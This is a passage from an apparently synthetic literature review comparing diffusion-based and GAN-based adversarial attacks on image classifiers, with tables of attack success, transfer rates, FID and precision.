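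They also restricted the attack to the coarse part of the noisy grid. That lowered the success rate from 67.1% to 64.4% and improved LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143. The trade-off is the same as with smoothing in Latent Transfer Attack but much milder, perhaps because the denoising steps have already removed some fine artefacts. The complete method beat the next best attack by 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the surrogate.

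### Querying the victim during denoising

All these attacks depend on a surrogate that resembles the victim. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, query the victim instead. They invert a photograph over only the last 5 of 20 denoising steps. At each step they try small random changes to the grid and use the probabilities the victim returns to estimate which direction raises its confidence in the most likely wrong class. They then move every number in the grid in that direction by a limited amount.

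With 720 queries per image, the average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell from 89.4% to 12.1%. The images stayed close to the photographs' distribution, with an FID of 59.6 compared with 57.8 for clean images. All the attacks in the comparison below target the same victims. Every attack except NatADiff alters the same photographs, while NatADiff generates new images from the class labels. The first three attacks have less access because they never query the victim.

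| Attack | Average accuracy of the victims (lower is stronger) | On four adversarially trained classifiers | FID on the eleven victims (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 34.5% | 66.1 |
| Querying the victim, 720 queries | 12.1% | 9.6% | 59.6 |

NatADiff leads ACA by only 4.3 points here, compared with 15.3 in Collins and colleagues' own test with ResNet-50, and the lead almost disappears on the adversarially trained classifiers. The ranking of transfer attacks evidently depends a lot on the choice of surrogate and victim models.

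Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tested a variant in which the prompt steers each denoising step toward the class that the victim currently ranks second. Used alone, this was a weak attack, leaving ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 85.2%. Changing the grid with half the usual queries lowered accuracy to 20.8%, and combining the two methods lowered it to 14.2%. But the prompt also raised FID by about 3, because it can add visible features of the other class.

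They adapted Latent-HSJA, the hard-label attack on StyleGAN2's codes, to the same noisy grid. The attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% after 360 queries, but only to 45.2% after 7,200. The search ends at the classifier's decision boundary, and saving the image with 256 levels per colour often pushes it back to the correct side. Success rates for hard-label attacks may therefore be too high if they are measured before the images are saved.

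### BigGAN and a diffusion model on the same victims

*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two kinds of generator. It tested Song and colleagues' latent search on BigGAN and its own attack on a latent diffusion model of the same family as Stable Diffusion. The diffusion attack adds the victim's gradient at every denoising step and adjusts the starting noise after each complete run. Both attacks used ResNet50's gradients. In the table, precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones.

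| Measure | BigGAN | AdvDiff, aimed at a chosen class | AdvDiff, any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ResNet50 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Transfer to ResNet-152 | 30.8% | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Transfer to Inception v3 | 35.3% | 14.9% | 42.7% |
| Transfer to ViT-B, a transformer | 30.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Transfer to BEiT, a transformer | 69.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| FID before and after the attack | 19.3, 25.4 | 12.3, 16.2 | 12.3, 22.8 |
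| Precision before and after | 0.95, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.85 |
| Seconds per image | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

The diffusion images are better in absolute terms, but mainly because the diffusion model was better to begin with. The attack raised FID by 32% for both BigGAN and the default version of AdvDiff. That version also transferred worse than BigGAN to three of the four other classifiers. The untargeted version transferred better than BigGAN to all four, but its FID rose by 85%. Precision fell less for both versions of AdvDiff than for BigGAN.

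Dai and colleagues argue that GANs are unsuited to such attacks. One large change to a GAN's short latent code can move it away from the codes used in training, which may distort the picture or turn it into the target class. A diffusion model spreads the change over many small steps. Their examples include BigGAN mushrooms that became the target object, but they judged how often this happens using precision and a related score rather than human labels.

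Collins and colleagues point out that when an ordinary classifier's gradient steers a diffusion model's denoising, the process tends to settle on the nearest image that fools that classifier, usually a natural picture with a faint noise pattern. This would explain why AdvDiff's default version transfers poorly. It would also fit its LPIPS of 0.03, against 0.50 for BigGAN, if those scores compare each image with its unattacked version. On this view, the default attack's image quality is good because the attack behaves much like a noise-based one.

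The generator and the search method change together in this comparison, so it can't show which one causes the differences. It also doesn't test the Stable Diffusion decoder without denoising. A cleaner experiment would use the same victim models and classes throughout, and minimise the same loss through BigGAN's z, the decoder's latent grid and the full denoising process. People would then label the results.
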